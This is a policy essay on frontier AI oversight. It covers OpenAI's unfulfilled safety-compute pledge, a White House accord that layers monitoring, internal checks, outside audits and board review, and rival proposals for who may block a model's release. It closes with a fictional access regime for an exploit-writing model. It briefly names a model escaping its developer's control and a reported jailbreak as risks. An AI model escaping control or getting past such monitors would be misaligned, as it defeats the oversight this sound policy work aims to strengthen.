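The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Sam Altman repeated the 20% figure that summer as a commitment to safety research. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* pointed out that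 the original allocation was for the team whose leaders had left.

Fortune's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. OpenAI probably gave the team much less than people thought it had promised. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording has several possible meanings.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of yearly computing capacity by July 2023 and its capacity tripled in the following year. The pledge could mean 20 units every year, 20 units spread over four years (an average of 5 a year), or 20% of whatever capacity the company had at the time, which would be 60 units in the second year. Safety researchers would get 12 times as much that year under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. Under the least generous reading, OpenAI could also put off providing most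 of the 20 units until the last year, which ends in July 2027.

Outsiders could not check any of these readings because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team received, and they had no right to inspect its records. OpenAI also did not define safety research precisely enough for an auditor to measure the compute spent on it. If the term includes routine work to stop a chatbot from giving rude answers, a company might reach 20% without changing anything.

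The missing measure would be fairly simple. A company could publish a definition of safety work and report each month how many chip-hours went to projects that met it. Suppose it reports 120,000 safety hours out of a million, or 12%. An auditor then checks a random sample of those hours against the scheduling logs and finds that 30% went to ordinary product work. The corrected share is 8.4%. The company can dispute how the auditor classified particular jobs.

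It is unclear whether any leading developer now reports such a share. Anthropic has come close with a figure for staff. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security work. That is a real commitment, but the figure does not show how much compute was moved with them, and researchers can't run large experiments without chips.

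OpenAI has since let outsiders see much more of its work. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Their announced tasks concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. With that access, they could probably also check a compute pledge if OpenAI asked them to.

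### What the September accord requires

OpenAI linked these agreements to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment sets out four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems found.

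The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) also reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but does not explain how it would operate.

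None of the four layers sets rules for access. An auditor could confirm that a model's safeguards block every dangerous request, and the board could fix every fault in them, while staff wrongly refused applications from many rural hospitals. A company could cheaply check for such mistakes by giving the same auditor a random sample of refused applications and showing the board committee the results.

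### Can anyone evaluate the federal framework?

Outsiders cannot evaluate a rule without seeing the rule or its results. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share its framework for reviewing new models only with selected companies. In June, officials had told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

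Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that ruled on the Diffusion Rule. Researchers therefore can't tell how consistently officials apply the threshold for a covered frontier model.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, like the published performance limits in chip export rules. Developers would know whether to expect a review, and outsiders could later ask whether the screen had flagged the right models.

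### Who could block a model?

Several proposals from 2026 would change who reviews these decisions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published proposed changes to Executive Order 14409 in October. That month, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Anthropic's chief executive outlined stronger legislation at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post, calls for a standing group of organisations to get early access to every major model and report publicly on whether it is safe to release.

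| Proposal | Who may block a model | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | No new power to block; federal agencies decide which models are covered | Assessment by a defence-sponsored research centre | Not among its two main recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Normally to a higher court |
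| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or authorised testers | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities | Not among its five principles |
| Standing early-access group | The developer at first; later, perhaps, the group by withholding a large majority | Members' own tests and experience | None proposed |

The National Security Agency helps to write the government's classified test and also applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department choose research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess the evaluations. These centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would examine. But the Defense Department sponsors them and also contains the NSA, so they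 would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government.

Liu also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions that organisations perform. This may help refused applicants more than Liu's other recommendation. A refused water company, for example, could point to the criterion that officials had misapplied, which is the least it would need for a useful appeal.

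Anthropic's draft bill gives developers much stronger protection. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

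Based on the public evidence, the Commerce Department would probably have failed this test in June, because the reported jailbreak fell far short of $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's customers would then have kept access to Fable, and the department would have had to explain its decision to a judge.

The same test could allow the release of a model that should be delayed. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a model will cause $20 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, but a judge might reasonably decide that a 5% chance is not an imminent risk. The court must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

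Anthropic's draft is also hard to correct. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. If cheap, undemanding audits became the norm, Congress would have to pass another law to fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, includes standards for evaluators and would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

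Amodei's plan, published six weeks after the draft leaked, goes much further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one, which would ration their own access. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. According to La Nación, the company also postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January.

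Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and much of its effect would depend on details. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another for its own use. He also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee because they still want to protect their trade secrets. A regulator that can block models for "unacceptable risk" would need to define the term before a developer could argue about it on appeal.

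The standing early-access group would begin with no power. Its members would publish regular reports, and outsiders could compare the members' predictions with what happened after each release. Later, a release might require approval from a large majority of the members. With 50 members and a two-thirds rule, a developer would need 34 votes, so 17 members could block the release.

Those 17 might have a commercial reason to do so, because each week of delay prolongs their own advantage. A critic in the comments on *Proposal* objects more broadly that members will come from organisations that are already powerful. The reply there is that two or three months' exclusive access is a small advantage, that developers can see how members use a model, and that membership could rotate. But even two months may be harmful, because at the pace of Google's autumn launches, permanent members would always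 be at least two models ahead of everyone else. The group's public reports would be useful even if it never got a vote.

### A rule book for 50 early places

Suppose a developer has built Kestrel, a fictional model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks. The developer wants to offer 50 early places, about as many as Anthropic first offered in Project Glasswing. It could publish these rules before accepting applications.

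| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any organisation or open-source project whose software or services at least 100,000 people depend on, if it meets basic security requirements |
| Selection | Up to 60 points for the harm an attack would cause and 40 for the ability to repair flaws; a lottery settles ties |
| Places | 45 at the start, including 10 for open-source projects, and 5 held back for appeals |
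| Refusal | A decision within 10 working days, with the applicant's score, the lowest successful score and the reasons for lost points |
| Appeal | Within 14 days of refusal, to three outsiders who reply within 10 days and can award a place |
| Gate | Owners have repaired 80% of the serious flaws confirmed by day 60 |
| End date | Day 120, with one possible extension of 30 days |
| Monthly figures | Applications, refusals by reason, appeals won, waiting times, partners by sector and country, partners actually using the model, flaws confirmed and repaired, security incidents |

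The limit of 50 ends when the regime passes the gate or reaches its end date. Every applicant that meets the published requirements can then use Kestrel, and the public gets a version that refuses to write attacks. That refusal is a separate safeguard with its own yearly review, so ending the insiders' privilege doesn't give everyone an attack tool.

A regional water company applies and gets 48 points for potential harm and 15 for repair, a total of 63. The lowest successful score is 66. The company learns from its decision letter that it lost points because none of its staff can change the software that controls its pumps. On appeal, it produces a contract in which its supplier promises patches within two weeks. The panel raises the repair score to 25 and the total to 73, and the company takes one of the five places held back.

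If 40 applicants appeal and each of the three panel members spends two hours on every case, the appeals take 240 hours, or about five hours per place. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend correcting mistakes about who gets to defend a water supply. The developer signs a contract to follow the panel's rulings, because otherwise it could ignore inconvenient ones.

Partners could also misuse the gate by repairing flaws slowly to keep their competitors out, and the developer could pass it early by rating serious flaws as minor. An outside auditor therefore checks a sample of the severity ratings, and a partner that leaves its own code unrepaired without a good reason loses its place.

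#### The regime misses its gate

By day 60, partners have confirmed 1,000 serious flaws. Of these, 600 are in companies' own software, and the companies have repaired 540. The other 400 are in open-source projects, whose maintainers have repaired 60. That makes 600 repairs, 200 fewer than the gate requires.

Waiting would not work, because even if the companies repair their last 60 flaws, maintainers have to provide another 140 repairs, which would take until day 200 at their current rate of one a day. The rules therefore require the developer to publish the cause of the delay within a week and pay for more repair work, and forbid it to add more partners, who would only find more flaws. If the money raises the maintainers' rate to four a day from day 60, the regime passes its gate on day 95.

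If the money makes no difference, owners will have repaired 720 flaws by day 120. The appeal panel can extend the restriction by 30 days if it publishes its reasons, but at one repair a day, owners would repair only 30 more flaws in that time. The panel should probably refuse the extension, unless a few of the remaining flaws are exceptionally dangerous and their repairs are nearly ready.

#### A rival releases a similar model

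Suppose instead that the extra money works, and that on day 75 a rival publishes the weights of a model that also writes attacks. Owners have repaired 720 of the flaws by then, so 280 are still open. Kestrel's rules give outside testers three days to run both models on the same 200 old flaws. Kestrel produces working attacks for 100 of them, and the rival's model does so for 85.

The rules end the limit on places if a freely available model reaches at least 80% of Kestrel's result. The rival's model has reached 85%, so on day 78 every qualifying applicant gets Kestrel, even though the regime hasn't passed its gate. The developer also tells the owners of unrepaired software how to reduce the danger, for example by switching off a vulnerable feature.

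The public version still refuses to write attacks. The rival's model needs expensive hardware and some skill to run, and an unrestricted website would make the same attacks available to people with neither. If the rival's model had managed only 20 attacks, the limit would have stayed in place until the gate or the end date, and the testers would have published both scores so that applicants still waiting could see why the limit remained.
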